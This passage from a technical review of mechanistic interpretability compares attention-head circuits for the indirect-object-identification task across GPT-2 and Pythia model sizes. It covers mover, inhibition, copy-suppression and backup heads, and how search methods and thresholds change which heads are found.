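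Most of the other roles also come earlier in Medium, relative to its depth. Its induction heads are all before 0.4, while Small's are around 0.5, and its mover heads start at 0.61 or 0.65, compared with 0.82 in Small. Two models are too few to show that larger models complete the circuit proportionally earlier. *Talking Heads* (2024) found evidence for one inhibition head, 6.6 (relative depth 0.55), acting on a mover head, 9.5 (0.82), in Pythia 160M, which has 12 layers like Small. This inhibition head is at about the same relative depth as those in Medium. It's only one pair of heads, but it suggests that the difference between Small and Medium may have little to do with size.

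The number of heads in each role also differs. Small has three mover heads and four inhibition heads, while Medium has at least eight mover heads and three inhibition heads. The heads in each role therefore cannot be matched one to one, and Merullo and colleagues did not try to match them this way.

More detailed experiments could narrow down which of Medium's heads match which of Small's. Of Medium's three inhibition heads, only 12.3 writes against the name it attends to, which would lower that name's score directly. We could check whether one of Small's four does the same. We could also repeat the experiment on position and token signals in Medium. If Medium's inhibition heads relied mainly on the token signal, they would still count as inhibition heads but would work differently from Small's.

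### Testing a prediction on a second task

In Merullo and colleagues' second task, Colored Objects, the model has to name the color of one of three listed objects, such as a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter. Each prompt begins with a solved example to show that the answer should be a color. In 1,000 prompts, Medium always gave one of the three listed colors, but it chose the right one only 49.6% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing among the three.

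Merullo and colleagues traced this circuit in three stages as well. Duplicate-token and induction heads detect that the question repeats an object from the list. Three "content gatherer" heads, 11.6, 11.7 and 12.15, then attend from the last token to the question and pass on which object it is about, playing the role of inhibition heads in IOI. Finally, mover heads copy a color to the output. When they blocked the content gatherers' attention to the question, accuracy fell to 35%, about the level of guessing. Blocking the same attention in randomly chosen heads from those layers left accuracy at 49.9%.

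Of the 32 heads in the IOI and Colored Objects circuits, 25 (78%) are in both. Only the IOI circuit has the three inhibition heads and the negative head, and only the Colored Objects circuit has the three content gatherer heads. This much overlap is unusual. In the circuit for giving a year later than a starting year, only 3 of the 18 components were also in the IOI circuit. In the circuit for naming a country's capital, 4 of 16 were. These two figures are shares of each task's own circuit, while the 78% is a share of two circuits combined, so they are not strictly comparable, but the difference is large.

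Merullo and colleagues acknowledge that the exact percentage depends on the cutoff for including a head. They describe the cutoff as the top 2% of heads at each stage. But 2% of 384 heads is about 8, so three stages would give at most 24 heads per task, fewer than the 25 that the tasks supposedly share. The cutoff must have worked somewhat differently in practice.

The inhibition heads are active in Colored Objects too, but they spread their attention over all the colors and don't help. If an inhibition head generally steers mover heads away from whatever it attends to, making the inhibition heads attend to the two wrong colors should help the mover heads pick the right one. To test this, Merullo and colleagues forced inhibition heads 12.3, 13.4 and 13.13 to split their attention equally between the two wrong colors, and did the same with the negative head, 19.1.

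| Heads with forced attention | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 49.6% |
| Negative head only | 78.1% |
| Three inhibition heads only | 81.5% |
| All four | 93.7% |

The model made no new mistakes, and the mover heads also changed as predicted. On the 496 prompts that Medium originally answered correctly, the heads' attention to the wrong colors fell by 8.7% on average, and their direct contribution to the right answer roughly tripled. Heads that mattered more for the output before the intervention generally gained more from it (rank correlation 0.69).

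The researchers had to know which colors were wrong to point the heads at them, so the 93.7% doesn't measure what Medium can do by itself. The improvement from the negative head is unsurprising, because that head lowers the score of whatever it attends to. The result for the inhibition heads is more informative. One of them, 12.3, affects the output directly, but not enough to account for the improvement, and the mover heads' attention changed as one would expect from how inhibition works in Small. Forcing other heads in the same layers to attend to the wrong colors would have been a useful control. Merullo and colleagues don't report one, so we don't know how specific the effect is to these three heads.

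A description based on Small correctly predicted the effect of an intervention on Medium in a task with quite different text. This is good evidence that Medium has inhibition and mover heads, and that the link between them works outside the IOI task. It also supports the claim that the two models contain the same types of head, with similar connections.

The prediction provides very little evidence about which heads match, because it would have been the same whichever of Small's four inhibition heads corresponded to 12.3, or if none of them did. The 78% figure compares two tasks within Medium and doesn't measure how many of Medium's heads have counterparts in Small. A parallel experiment in Small would be hard to interpret, because Small performs poorly on Colored Objects.

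### Large and XL

For the two largest models, Merullo and colleagues did only the first stage, patching the path from each head to the logits. They then compared the ten most important heads for IOI with the ten most important for Colored Objects.

| Model | Ten most important heads for IOI | Relative depth | Also in the top ten for Colored Objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 20.14, 21.8, 22.0, 23.13, 26.14, 27.17, 29.0, 30.10, 30.13, 32.18 | 0.57–0.91 | 5 |
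| XL | 28.22, 35.17, 36.17, 37.15, 38.12, 39.4, 39.9, 40.4, 41.9, 42.7 | 0.60–0.89 | 0 |

The five shared heads in Large are 21.8, 22.0, 23.13, 26.14 and 27.17, and all are mover heads. Two random sets of ten from Large's 720 heads would share 0.14 heads on average, so five is far more than expected by chance. In XL, no head is in both top-ten lists. But when Merullo and colleagues examined what XL's top IOI heads do on Colored Objects, they found that four (35.17, 36.17, 38.12 and 39.4) were mover heads on both tasks and 39.9 was a negative head on both. These five heads kept their roles but mattered less for Colored Objects, so comparing top-ten lists misses the overlap.

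Merullo and colleagues suggest that a larger model has more routes through it, so two tasks are less likely to depend on exactly the same heads. This is plausible, but the figures for the three models don't establish a trend, because the 78% for Medium covers all three stages and uses a different cutoff, while those for Large and XL cover only the heads closest to the output.

If larger models spread a job over more heads, head 9.9 in Small may have only partial counterparts in XL. The depths of the mover heads would be little help in finding them, because they do not move steadily in one direction as the models get larger. The five mover heads identified in Large are at depths between 0.60 and 0.77, and the four in XL are between 0.74 and 0.83.

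No published work has used the same kind of tracing to list the inhibition, induction or duplicate-token heads for this task in Large or XL. The evidence shows that both models end the task with mover heads, but not that earlier heads control them in the same way as in Small.

*Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery* (Haider, Rizwan and colleagues, 2025) covers XL in less detail. Its method trains a mask to find which parts of a model can take their activations from an altered sentence without spoiling the answer. In Small, it kept about 34 heads in 6 of the 12 attention layers, and the reduced model was right 95.8% of the time. In XL, the circuit was spread over 28 of the 48 attention layers. The method does not assign roles to the heads it keeps, so these results can't be used to match parts of the circuit between models.

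Later work has mostly not filled the gap. *CircuitKIT* checks its search methods against the known IOI heads only in Small, partly because Wang and colleagues established the circuit there and partly because all six methods fit comfortably in memory. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a study of backup heads, uses Wang and colleagues' labels for Small. For other models, it relies on offset scores from repeated random tokens, which can't replace tracing the IOI circuit.

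### An earlier comparison of all four sizes

Researchers had intervened on the heads of every GPT-2 size before anyone described the IOI circuit. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, studied gender bias, and Wang and colleagues present path patching as a generalization of their approach. A typical prompt is "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she", which a model can continue with "was caring", if "she" is the nurse, or "was screaming", if "she" is the farmer. Vig and colleagues measured the model's preference as a ratio:

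$$y = \frac{P(\text{was screaming})}{P(\text{was caring})}$$

To measure a head's part in this, they kept the original text but gave the head the attention weights it would have had if the pronoun were "he". If $y'$ is the ratio after this change, the head's indirect effect is the average of

$$\frac{y'}{y} - 1$$

In every size, a few heads in the middle layers had much larger effects than the rest. In Small, changing just 10 heads had as much effect as changing all 144. Replacing the pronoun in the text generally had a larger effect in bigger models, averaging 0.25 in Small, 0.77 in Medium, 0.75 in Large and 1.05 in XL. These averages leave out examples with negative or very small effects, but the pattern was similar when Vig and colleagues included them.

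They also show where some of the important heads attend from the pronoun in the sentence about the nurse and the farmer. In the table, the "expected person" is the one who matches the pronoun by stereotype, such as the nurse for "she".

| Where the head attends | Small | Medium | Large | XL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected person | 5.10 | 10.12 | 15.6, 16.5 | – |
| Words after the expected person | 5.8 | 6.15, 10.9 | – | 16.5, 17.10 |
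| Other person | 4.6 | – | – | – |
| Words after the other person | – | – | 16.19 | 16.24 |

Small and Medium look similar here. Each has one head that attends to the expected person and at least one that attends to the words that follow. Small's head 5.10 and Medium's head 10.12 are also at nearly the same relative depth, 0.45 and 0.43. They are reasonable candidates for a match, but the evidence consists of similar attention in one example and large effects on the same task. Vig and colleagues did not compare what the two heads write or search for better matches. Kissane and colleagues describe head 5.10 differently, finding that its features track the general context of a passage.

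The larger models match less closely. Large and XL both have a head labeled 16.5 in the table, but the one in Large attends to the expected person's name, while the one in XL attends mainly to the word after it. XL has 12 more layers than Large, yet the heads shown for both are in layers 15 to 17. As with the inhibition heads in the IOI circuit, neither a head's label nor its relative depth would reliably identify the corresponding head in another model.

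The gender study and the IOI studies also have some heads in common. If Vig and colleagues number heads from 0, their head 5.8 in Small is one of Wang and colleagues' fuzzy induction heads, and their head 6.15 in Medium is one of Merullo and colleagues' induction heads. On the sentence about the nurse, both heads attend to the words after the person the pronoun is expected to refer to, even though the pronoun, unlike the second name in IOI sentences, does not repeat an earlier word. The two heads behave alike on two quite different kinds of text, so they are a better candidate pair than a shared label alone would make them. Their relative depths are 0.45 and 0.26. Nobody has yet compared their outputs or tested whether another of Medium's induction heads matches 5.8 more closely.

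## Negative heads: a similar mechanism with different effects

Small's IOI circuit has two negative heads, 10.7 and 11.10, which lower the score of the correct name. Medium's has one, 19.1, which lowers the score of the wrong name. All three push down whatever token they attend to, so 19.1 would match 10.7 if we compared what the heads write, but not if we compared how removing them changes the answer. To decide whether to pair them, we need to know why each head attends where it does.

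### Copy suppression in head 10.7

McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, studied head 10.7 on ordinary web text instead of a single task. They found that its main job is what they call copy suppression, which has three steps. Take the text "All's fair in love and":

1. Earlier parts of the model predict "love" as the next token, and "love" is already in the text.
2. Head 10.7 attends from "and" back to "love".
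3. The head lowers the logit of "love", which leaves more probability for "war".

Researchers sampled from the 5% of predictions where ablating the head did the most harm. In 80% of the sample, the model was already predicting a token from the text, and the head attended to that token and lowered its logit.

They also tested steps 2 and 3 on the weights of head 10.7. For step 3, they used the map from input tokens to output tokens, including the first MLP. If a head suppresses copying, attending to a token should lower that token's logit more than almost any other. For 84.70% of the tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary, the token's own logit was among the ten that head 10.7 lowered most.

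For step 2 they built a similar table from the QK circuit:

$$W_U\,(W_Q^{\top} W_K)\,\mathrm{MLP}_0(W_E)$$

Each row stands for a token that the model might be predicting, and each column for a token in the text. Each entry shows how strongly the head would attend to the column's token while the model predicts the row's token. In 95.72% of rows, the largest entry was in the column for the same token.

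GPT-2 uses the same matrix to embed and unembed tokens, so a head that attended to earlier copies of the current token might also do well on this test. McDougall and colleagues checked for this by replacing the query for a predicted token with one for the current token. Head 10.7 then matched tokens much less well, whereas duplicate-token head 3.0 matched them better.

Finally, they measured how much of the head's effect copy suppression explains. They deleted everything the head does except two things. It could still read from the 5% of earlier tokens that the model was predicting most strongly, and it could still lower the logits of those tokens. If $D_{\text{kept}}$ is how far this moves the model's output probabilities from normal, and $D_{\text{removed}}$ is how far they move when the head's whole direct effect is ablated, then

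$$\text{effect explained} = 1 - \frac{D_{\text{kept}}}{D_{\text{removed}}} = 76.9\%$$

This is an unusually thorough account of one head, but the percentage falls to 45% when measured by absolute changes in the model's loss. Many other heads in Small's last three layers also scored above 50% on ablations of this kind, although head 10.7 scored highest. A moderate score is therefore weak evidence that copy suppression is a head's main role.

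Copy suppression may also explain some heads that Olsson and colleagues could not account for. These heads attend like induction heads but lower the logit of the token they attend to. McDougall and colleagues found that head 10.7 did this more than any other head in GPT-2 Small on repeated random tokens.

### Why head 10.7 lowers the right name

In the sentence about Mary and John, mover heads 9.6 and 9.9 have already made "Mary" a more likely prediction by layer 10. A copy-suppression head should then attend to "Mary" and make it less likely. McDougall and colleagues tested this by replacing the mover heads' input to the negative heads with activations from sentences with three names. The negative heads normally attend much more to "Mary" than to the first "John". After the replacement, the difference was only 0.08 for head 10.7 and 0.0006 for head 11.10.

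The prediction of "Mary" only partly explains head 10.7's attention to "Mary". McDougall and colleagues split the mover heads' output into a part along the unembedding vector for "Mary" and a part perpendicular to it. The perpendicular part contributed slightly more to 10.7's preference for "Mary", and the researchers do not know what it represents.

Lowering the right answer in IOI does not make 10.7 a harmful head. On web text it reduces the model's loss on average, even though it hurts almost as many individual predictions as it helps. Whether it helps depends on whether the token it suppresses was the right one. If a head lowers each name in proportion to the attention it pays to that name, its direct effect on the logit difference is roughly

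$$\Delta = c\,(a_{\text{John}} - a_{\text{Mary}})$$

where $a$ is the head's total attention to a name and $c$ is a positive number. Suppose $c$ is 4. A head that gives 0.6 of its attention to "Mary" and 0.1 to "John" lowers the logit difference by 2. If the two amounts of attention were swapped, the same head would raise it by 2. The sign of a head's effect on IOI therefore can't show by itself whether two heads have different mechanisms.

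### Two accounts of Medium's negative heads

McDougall and colleagues ran the QK test on every head in Medium. The two heads that stood out most were among the three with the most negative direct effect on the logits in the IOI task. This suggests that Medium, like Small, has copy-suppression heads that lower the correct name's logit. But the appendix that reports this gives no OV test or ablation results for Medium, and its text does not name the two heads. Nobody has published a figure for Medium comparable to the 76.9%.

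Merullo and colleagues describe a head in GPT-2 Medium, 19.1, that behaves differently. From the last token, it attends only to the second mention of the repeated name and lowers that name's logit. Of all Medium's heads, 19.1 made the largest direct contribution to the right answer.

The two papers are probably about different heads, because McDougall and colleagues picked out heads that work against the right name, while 19.1 works for it. If so, Medium has both kinds, and the two unnamed heads are more likely than 19.1 to be counterparts of 10.7 and 11.10.

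Merullo and colleagues may report only one negative head because they looked for heads whose patching lowers the logit difference, and patching a head that suppresses the right name would raise it. Wang and colleagues, by contrast, included heads with effects in both directions when they studied Small. Another possibility is that head 19.1 is one of the unnamed heads and attended to a different name on McDougall and colleagues' sentences. Neither paper cites the other. Running the QK test and the direct-effect measurement on the same sentences, and listing the top heads by number, would settle the question.

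Merullo and colleagues also patched the paths into head 19.1's queries to find the heads that determine where it attends. They found heads 16.0, 18.2 and 18.9, none of which is among the mover or inhibition heads they name. They saw no clear pattern in where 16.0 and 18.2 attend, but they say that 18.9 tends to attend to color words, which is puzzling because this was the IOI task.

This looks like a real difference from Small, where the mover heads largely determine where the negative heads attend, but the patching could have hidden the mover heads' influence in Medium. If 19.1 did suppress whatever the mover heads predict, patching a mover head with its output from a sentence where "John" is the right answer would strengthen the prediction of "John". Head 19.1 would then suppress "John" more, and the logit difference would rise. A search for patches that lower the logit difference would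 miss this effect.

Merullo and colleagues suggest that GPT-2 Medium may control the attention of its mover heads and its negative head separately because it is larger than GPT-2 Small. But results from Pythia make size an unlikely explanation.

### Helpful suppression in Pythia

In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) found copy-suppression heads that help with IOI in Pythia models. They explain that the model already predicts both names strongly when these heads act, and that the heads lower the prediction of whichever name is repeated most. As in GPT-2 Medium, the inhibition heads that steer the mover heads do not steer the copy-suppression heads.

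The explanation is plausible, but the appendix they cite for it only defines their scores. Their selection also favored helpful heads. When they analyzed the circuit over training, they kept a head only if it scored above 10% on the relevant test and removing it lowered the logit difference. A head that suppressed the right name would fail the second condition. The 10% threshold is also low, given how many of Small's heads score above 50% on similar ablations. Their results show that Pythia has helpful suppressing heads, but don't rule out harmful ones.

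In *Copying Before Suppression*, Dahiya and Blondin (2026) measured some of these heads in more detail. In each of three fully trained Pythia models, they chose the head for which replacing its output with its average output lowered the logit difference most. They then measured how much that head attended from the last token to the second mention of the repeated name, and how far its output pointed along that name's unembedding vector.

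| Model | Head | Attention to second mention | Output along the name's vector | Logit difference, normal | Logit difference, head replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | 8.9 | 0.93 | −6.22 | 3.79 | 1.13 |
| Pythia 410M | 12.12 | 0.34 | −2.10 | 3.09 | 1.34 |
| Pythia 1B | 11.0 | 0.53 | −7.27 | 3.23 | 1.63 |

All three heads resemble Medium's 19.1 more than Small's 10.7. Pythia 160M is no deeper than Small, so a model does not need Medium's size to have a head that suppresses the wrong name.

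The same model may have both kinds. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) list roles for heads in Pythia 160M, which they attribute to Tigges and colleagues. Head 8.9 is listed as helping by lowering the wrong name's score, and 9.5 as hurting by lowering the right name's score, possibly because 9.5 is a layer later, when the right name may be more strongly predicted. However, *Talking Heads* treats 9.5 as a mover head. Haklay and colleagues also question the published label of head 2.6 in this model as a previous-token head, since it gave the previous token its highest attention in only 42% of cases on general text.

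Evidence from refits of Small is less clear. Dahiya and Blondin identify a helpful "suppressing head" in each of two refits. Replacing head 10.10 in the first lowered the logit difference by 1.93, and replacing head 10.7 in the second lowered it by 1.51. But they report no attention patterns or outputs for these heads, and replacing a mover head or an inhibition head could have the same effect. The shared number 10.7 is a coincidence.

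In another refit, McDougall and colleagues found a head that attends equally to the right name and the second mention of the wrong one. Like Small's negative heads, it works against the right name less when they ablate the mover heads. Its behavior falls between that of Small's head 10.7 and Medium's head 19.1, which suggests those two may not be entirely separate types.

### One mechanism or two roles

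These findings have two possible explanations. All the heads may do copy suppression, and suppress different names because earlier heads predict different names. Or some heads may attend to a name because the model is predicting it, while others attend to it because it is repeated. In that case, "negative head" would cover two roles that share only the final step of suppressing the attended name.

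The first reading can explain more than it might seem to. "John" occurs twice in the sentence and "Mary" once, so a head that treated the names equally would give "John" twice as much attention in total. Let $z_J$ be the head's attention score (before the softmax) for each "John", and $z_M$ its score for "Mary". Then

$$\frac{a_{\text{John}}}{a_{\text{Mary}}} = \frac{2e^{z_J}}{e^{z_M}}$$

The head lowers "John" more than "Mary" whenever $z_M - z_J$ is less than $\ln 2$, or about 0.69. A copy-suppression head could therefore help when the model predicts the names about equally and hurt once the mover heads have made "Mary" clearly more likely. This is one way Tigges and colleagues' explanation could work.

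But such a head would divide its attention between the two mentions of "John". Medium's head 19.1 attends only to the second, and head 8.9 in Pythia 160M puts 93% of its attention there. Something must distinguish the second "John" from the first. It could be information that the name has occurred before, or its later position.

Two other findings favor the second reading for 19.1. Several of Medium's mover heads are in layers 15 to 18, so they have probably promoted the right name before 19.1 acts, yet 19.1 attends to the wrong one. In the Colored Objects task, which also involves plenty of copying to suppress, Merullo and colleagues found that 19.1 gave most of its attention to the first token and typically less than 5% to the colors. The second finding is weaker evidence, because Medium often doesn't strongly favor one color, and copy suppression may need one strong prediction.

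The Pythia evidence does not favor either reading. Dahiya and Blondin replaced the output of the first MLP with its output on a sentence where the second "John" was a different name. Attention to the second mention fell from 0.93 to 0.68 in Pythia 160M and also fell in the two larger models. But the replacement both removed the repetition and changed the name information available to the head at that position, so either change could have caused the fall.

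Copying the fully trained weights of head 8.9 into an early version of Pythia 160M that still preferred the wrong name raised the logit difference from −0.75 to 0.85. In that early model, "John" was both the repeated name and the more strongly predicted one, so both readings predict this result.

To separate the readings, an experiment would have to change the prediction without changing the repetition, and vice versa. For 19.1, it could use the sentence about Mary and John:

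1. Add a multiple of $u_{\text{Mary}} - u_{\text{John}}$ to the stream from which 19.1 forms its query at "to", where $u$ is a name's unembedding vector. Leave the keys and the rest of the model alone. The head then receives a stronger prediction of "Mary", but "John" is still the repeated name.
2. Restore the normal query. Replace only the head's key at the second "John" with its key for "John" in "When Mary and Alice went to the store, John gave a drink to". The name and its position are the same, but this "John" has not occurred before.
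3. As a control, repeat step 1 with the vector of a name that is not in the sentence.

| Change | If attention follows prediction | If attention follows repetition |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger prediction of "Mary" | Moves to "Mary", and the head starts to hurt | Stays on the second "John" |
| "John" no longer marked as repeated | Stays on the second "John" | Falls |
| Stronger prediction of an absent name | Little change in the balance between the names | Little change |

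McDougall and colleagues did something close to step 1 in Small. When they added more of head 9.9's output along the "Mary" vector to the negative heads' queries, those heads attended more to "Mary". Nobody has reported the same test for 19.1 or the two unnamed heads in Medium.

Some of 19.1's attention could well move to "Mary" while some stays on "John". The experiment should therefore include Small's 10.7, whose attention already depends on more than the predicted name. Without that comparison, a partial shift in 19.1 could be mistaken for a difference between the models when it is normal for copy suppression.

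## How backups, prompts and search methods change which heads are found

The published IOI circuit for GPT-2 Small includes backup heads and the one for GPT-2 Medium does not. This may not reflect a real difference between the models, because Merullo and colleagues never knocked out Medium's mover heads to look for backups. Similar circuits can also look different when researchers use different test sentences or a different rule for which heads to include.

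### Backup heads hide what mover heads do

If backup heads make up for the loss of a mover head, which researchers call self-repair, ablating the mover head barely changes the output, so it looks unimportant. A backup head also looks unimportant, because removing it from an intact model changes little.

Gong and colleagues measured self-repair in GPT-2 Small. On their IOI sentences, the intact model had a logit difference of 2.57. The table compares the total drop from ablating heads one at a time with the drop from ablating them all together.

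| Heads ablated | Sum of separate drops | Drop when ablated together |
|---|---|---|
| 3 mover heads | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| 8 backup heads | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All 11 | 0.67 | 1.30 |

Removing either group of heads lowers the logit difference by about 0.3, but removing both lowers it by 1.30, almost twice the sum of the separate drops. Someone who ablated only the mover heads would conclude that they account for about a tenth of the logit difference. Half of it remains with all 11 heads removed, so other parts of the model must also favor the right name.

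Some of the repair comes from copy suppression, since negative heads have less to suppress once the mover heads are removed. The backup heads, by contrast, attend more to the right name. McDougall and colleagues found evidence in Small's weights that the mover heads' output normally keeps the backup heads from attending to that name.

Path patching avoids part of the problem because it holds the other heads fixed, so backups can't respond. Both the Small and the Medium studies found their mover heads this way, so self-repair probably didn't hide many of them. But a backup head that is nearly inactive in the intact model has little direct effect, so path patching will miss it unless researchers remove the mover heads first.

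### Conditional co-ablation, step by step

Gong and colleagues' method, conditional co-ablation, measures how much more a head matters once the main heads are gone.

1. Choose a set $S$ of main heads. For IOI in Small, these are mover heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0.
2. Run the intact model and save its logits. Then ablate each remaining head $u$ alone and measure how much the logits change.
3. Ablate all of $S$ together and save the new logits as a second starting point.
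4. Keep $S$ ablated, ablate each remaining head as well, one at a time, and measure the change from the second starting point.
5. Subtract the change in step 2 from the change in step 4, and rank the heads by the result.

To measure a change, let $\Delta_u(t)$ be the change in token $t$'s logit and $p(t)$ the intact model's probability for that token. The size of the change on one prompt is

$$E(u) = \sum_t p(t)\,\big(\Delta_u(t) - \bar{\Delta}_u\big)^2, \qquad \bar{\Delta}_u = \sum_t p(t)\,\Delta_u(t)$$

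Subtracting the mean $\bar{\Delta}_u$ matters because adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities as they were. After averaging over prompts, a head's score is

$$\text{score}(u) = E(u \mid S) - E(u)$$

where $E(u \mid S)$ is the change from step 4. A head with $E(u) = 0.02$ and $E(u \mid S) = 0.30$ scores 0.28 and is a likely backup. A head at 0.30 both times scores 0, however important it is, because its importance doesn't depend on the mover heads.

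The method needs two ablations per head, which comes to fewer than 300 in Small. Testing every pair of heads there would take about 10,000. In Medium, the method took less than a minute on one graphics processor.

### Backups in Small, Medium and Large

GPT-2 Small's IOI circuit is the only one with a published list of backup heads to check against. Gong and colleagues' method ranked a randomly chosen backup from that list above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with about 60% when they ranked heads by ablating each one alone. The method worked just as well when $S$ contained only one of the three mover heads.

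The ranking is much less reliable for individual heads. In the first version of the paper, only four of the top ten were on the published list. Head 11.2 came first, although ablating it after the mover heads slightly raised the logit difference. Head 1.10 was also in the top ten, but it hardly attends to the right name and seems to disrupt the output in some more general way. A few others, such as 11.1, may be real backups that Wang and colleagues missed.

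The revised version compares the scores with a more direct measure of repair. Gong and colleagues ablated the mover heads, held one other head at its normal output so that it could not respond, and recorded how much further the logit difference fell. Across heads, the rank correlation between this measure and the score was only about 0.20. I would therefore use the method to shortlist heads, then test each one.

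The evidence for the backups as a group is stronger. In the first version, ablating the mover heads lowered the logit difference only from 2.53 to 2.42. It fell to 1.86 when Gong and colleagues also held the backup heads at their normal outputs, and to 1.37 when they removed the backups instead. So about half of the repair came from a change in the backups' outputs.

A simpler method, which ranks heads by how closely the size of their output rises and falls with that of the mover heads, finds the backups about as well. But its top eight also included inhibition head 8.10 and both negative heads, 10.7 and 11.10, which shows that heads that are active together can have quite different, even opposite, roles.

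The first version also covers Medium and Large. Neither has a published list of backup heads, so Gong and colleagues chose the mover heads by their direct contribution to the answer, ran the same procedure, and checked whether the heads it found produced larger outputs after the mover heads were removed. The output of the heads it found grew by 15% in Small, 5% in Medium and 13% in Large, while the output of other heads hardly changed. This suggests that all three models have heads that respond to the removal, but the 5% increase is small, and a larger output may not favor the correct name. Gong and colleagues do not claim that these heads are verified backups, and the revised version omits the results.

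They ran a similar test on induction, using repeated random tokens. The table shows how far the log-probability of the right token fell.

| Heads ablated | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main induction heads | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| Main heads and random others | 0.81 | 0.43 | 0.29 |
| Main heads and the backups found | 8.5 | 8.1 | 1.62 |

Small and Medium look alike here, but the results depend heavily on which heads are chosen as the main ones. For Small, Gong and colleagues used the four induction heads of the IOI circuit, two of which fit the definition only loosely. This probably helps explain why removing them had so little effect, whereas Richard Wang's ablation of Small's top five induction heads wiped out most of its improvement on repeated text. In other model families, removing the next-strongest induction heads often did about as much damage as removing the backups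 the method found, so a "backup" for induction may just be another induction head.

The distinction between mover and backup heads may be similarly unclear. Medium has more mover heads than Small, and some of the weaker ones could be counterparts of Small's backup heads. A search limited to heads with the same label would miss these matches. A fairer comparison would include every head in either model that can copy the right name, and measure each one before and after removing the strongest.

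### Sentences that should break the circuit

Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested Small's circuit on sentences that its supposed algorithm cannot handle. They inserted "Mary was happy" before John gives the drink, so both names occur twice and eliminating repeated names leaves no answer. In a longer variant, Mary also sits on a bench, so the correct name occurs three times and the incorrect one twice. The table gives the logit differences for the full model and for the circuit alone, with everything outside it ablated.

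| Times "Mary" occurs | Full model | Circuit alone | Circuit as a share of the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.48 | 3.12 | 90% |
| 2 | 2.12 | 2.72 | 129% |
| 3 | 1.23 | 3.17 | 259% |

The full model gets worse but still prefers the right name, while the circuit alone does far better than the full model. Nainani and colleagues attributed the circuit's better performance to the way it was tested. Ablating everything outside the circuit also cuts the routes by which the repeated "Mary" would reach the duplicate-token and induction heads. Only the second "John" still reaches them, so the inhibition heads can steer the mover heads away from only "John", which is the wrong answer. Inhibition head 8.6, for example, divides its attention between the second "Mary" and the second "John" in the full model, but attends mostly to "John" in the isolated circuit.

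An artifact like this could make two models look more alike than they are. Even if Small and Medium handled these sentences differently, both circuits might still give the right answer when tested in isolation, because the ablation had removed the competing information. Comparing each head's attention in the full model with its attention in the isolated circuit, as Nainani and colleagues did, would reveal the artifact.

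They also searched for new circuits on the changed sentences. Both new circuits contained all the heads of the original and added connections from the extra words. The overlap in connections with the original circuit was 92% for the shorter variant and 85% for the longer one. The heads therefore changed less than the connections, at least for these changes in GPT-2 Small. This supports comparing lists of heads, but it gives less support to claims about roles, which also depend on each head's inputs.

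### Different circuits for the same computation

A search can return a different circuit after a change that leaves the task the same. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) gave five Pythia models a copying task. Each input has five random words, a target word, ten other words, and then the first five again, and the model has to predict the target. They used five sets of words: four frequency bands, from fairly rare to very common, and a mixed set that followed the words' natural frequencies. They ran three searches for each model and word set, which produced 75 circuits.

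The circuits for different bands contained different connections, and the circuits for rarer words tended to be larger. Even so, the models seem to copy rare and common words by similar mechanisms. Connections that appeared only in the circuit for one band also helped on the others, and in every model except the smallest, the connections shared by most bands were enough for at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Swapping internal activations between bands also gave no sign of different computations.

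To check that their method could detect a difference, Bayat Makou and colleagues also trained small transformers to follow two rules, copying a word after one cue and answering from memory after another. In six of these models, where ablations had already confirmed that the rules used different components, the same search and tests detected the difference. This makes the result for word frequency fairly convincing, though it does not rule out differences at particular token positions or among the features inside a head.

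Repeated searches within one band also returned different connections. The model, the task and the kind of word were the same each time, so the differences can only have come from which words were drawn and how the search responded to them. A similar difference between Small and Medium is therefore poor evidence that the two models work differently.

Some changes of prompt do alter the mechanism. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* reported that, in IOI sentences, the signals that control head 9.9's attention depend on which name comes first. To test whether a change of prompt has altered the mechanism, researchers can run a circuit found on one set of prompts on another set. To compare Small and Medium, they would need to use the same sentences and the same altered sentences in both models, then repeat the search with a second template.

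### Thresholds and scoring rules

Bayat Makou and colleagues used a search method called ACDC, which goes through a model's connections and cuts each one whose removal changes the output by less than a threshold. They set the threshold separately for each model, balancing the size of the remaining circuit against how well it reproduced the model's output. Two of their models match GPT-2 Small and Medium in width and in number of layers and heads.

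| | Pythia 160M | Pythia 410M |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 model of the same shape | Small | Medium |
| Connections in the model | 11,467 | 80,581 |
| Threshold | 0.00063 | 0.00025 |
| Share of connections kept | 12.2% | 4.3% |
| Approximate number kept | 1,400 | 3,500 |

Which model has the smaller circuit depends on how size is measured. The larger model's circuit is a third the size of the smaller model's as a share of the model, but two and a half times the size as a count. Raising or lowering the threshold by one step, a factor of about 2.5, changed the size of the circuits two- or threefold, but changed how well they carried over between bands by at most 5.5 percentage points. The analyst's choice of threshold therefore has a large effect on circuit size but little effect on the conclusion about shared computation.

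Results also depend on which connections a test keeps. If a circuit includes one connection from a head, some tests keep all of that head's outgoing connections. This raised the circuits' apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected connections. Lists of heads also leave out which connections matter, so two models could have matching lists but connect the heads differently.

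Changing the search method can matter as much as changing the threshold. EAP-IG, a faster method, uses gradients to estimate each connection's effect separately and keeps the highest-scoring connections, which may not form a working circuit. At the same circuit size, its circuits recovered 2% to 15% of the accuracy of the Pythia models larger than 160M parameters, compared with 79% to 99% for ACDC.

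### Ranking heads by their gradients

Most of these methods need pairs of normal and altered sentences, and the choice of alteration affects the result. *Beyond Patching* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) ranks heads without altered sentences.

1. They take 100 examples of a task, each in five wordings, and compute the gradient for each one, which shows how a small change in each weight would affect the model's error. They average over the five wordings to reduce the influence of phrasing.
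2. For the heads in each layer, they find the few directions that account for 95% of the gradients' total squared size across the examples.
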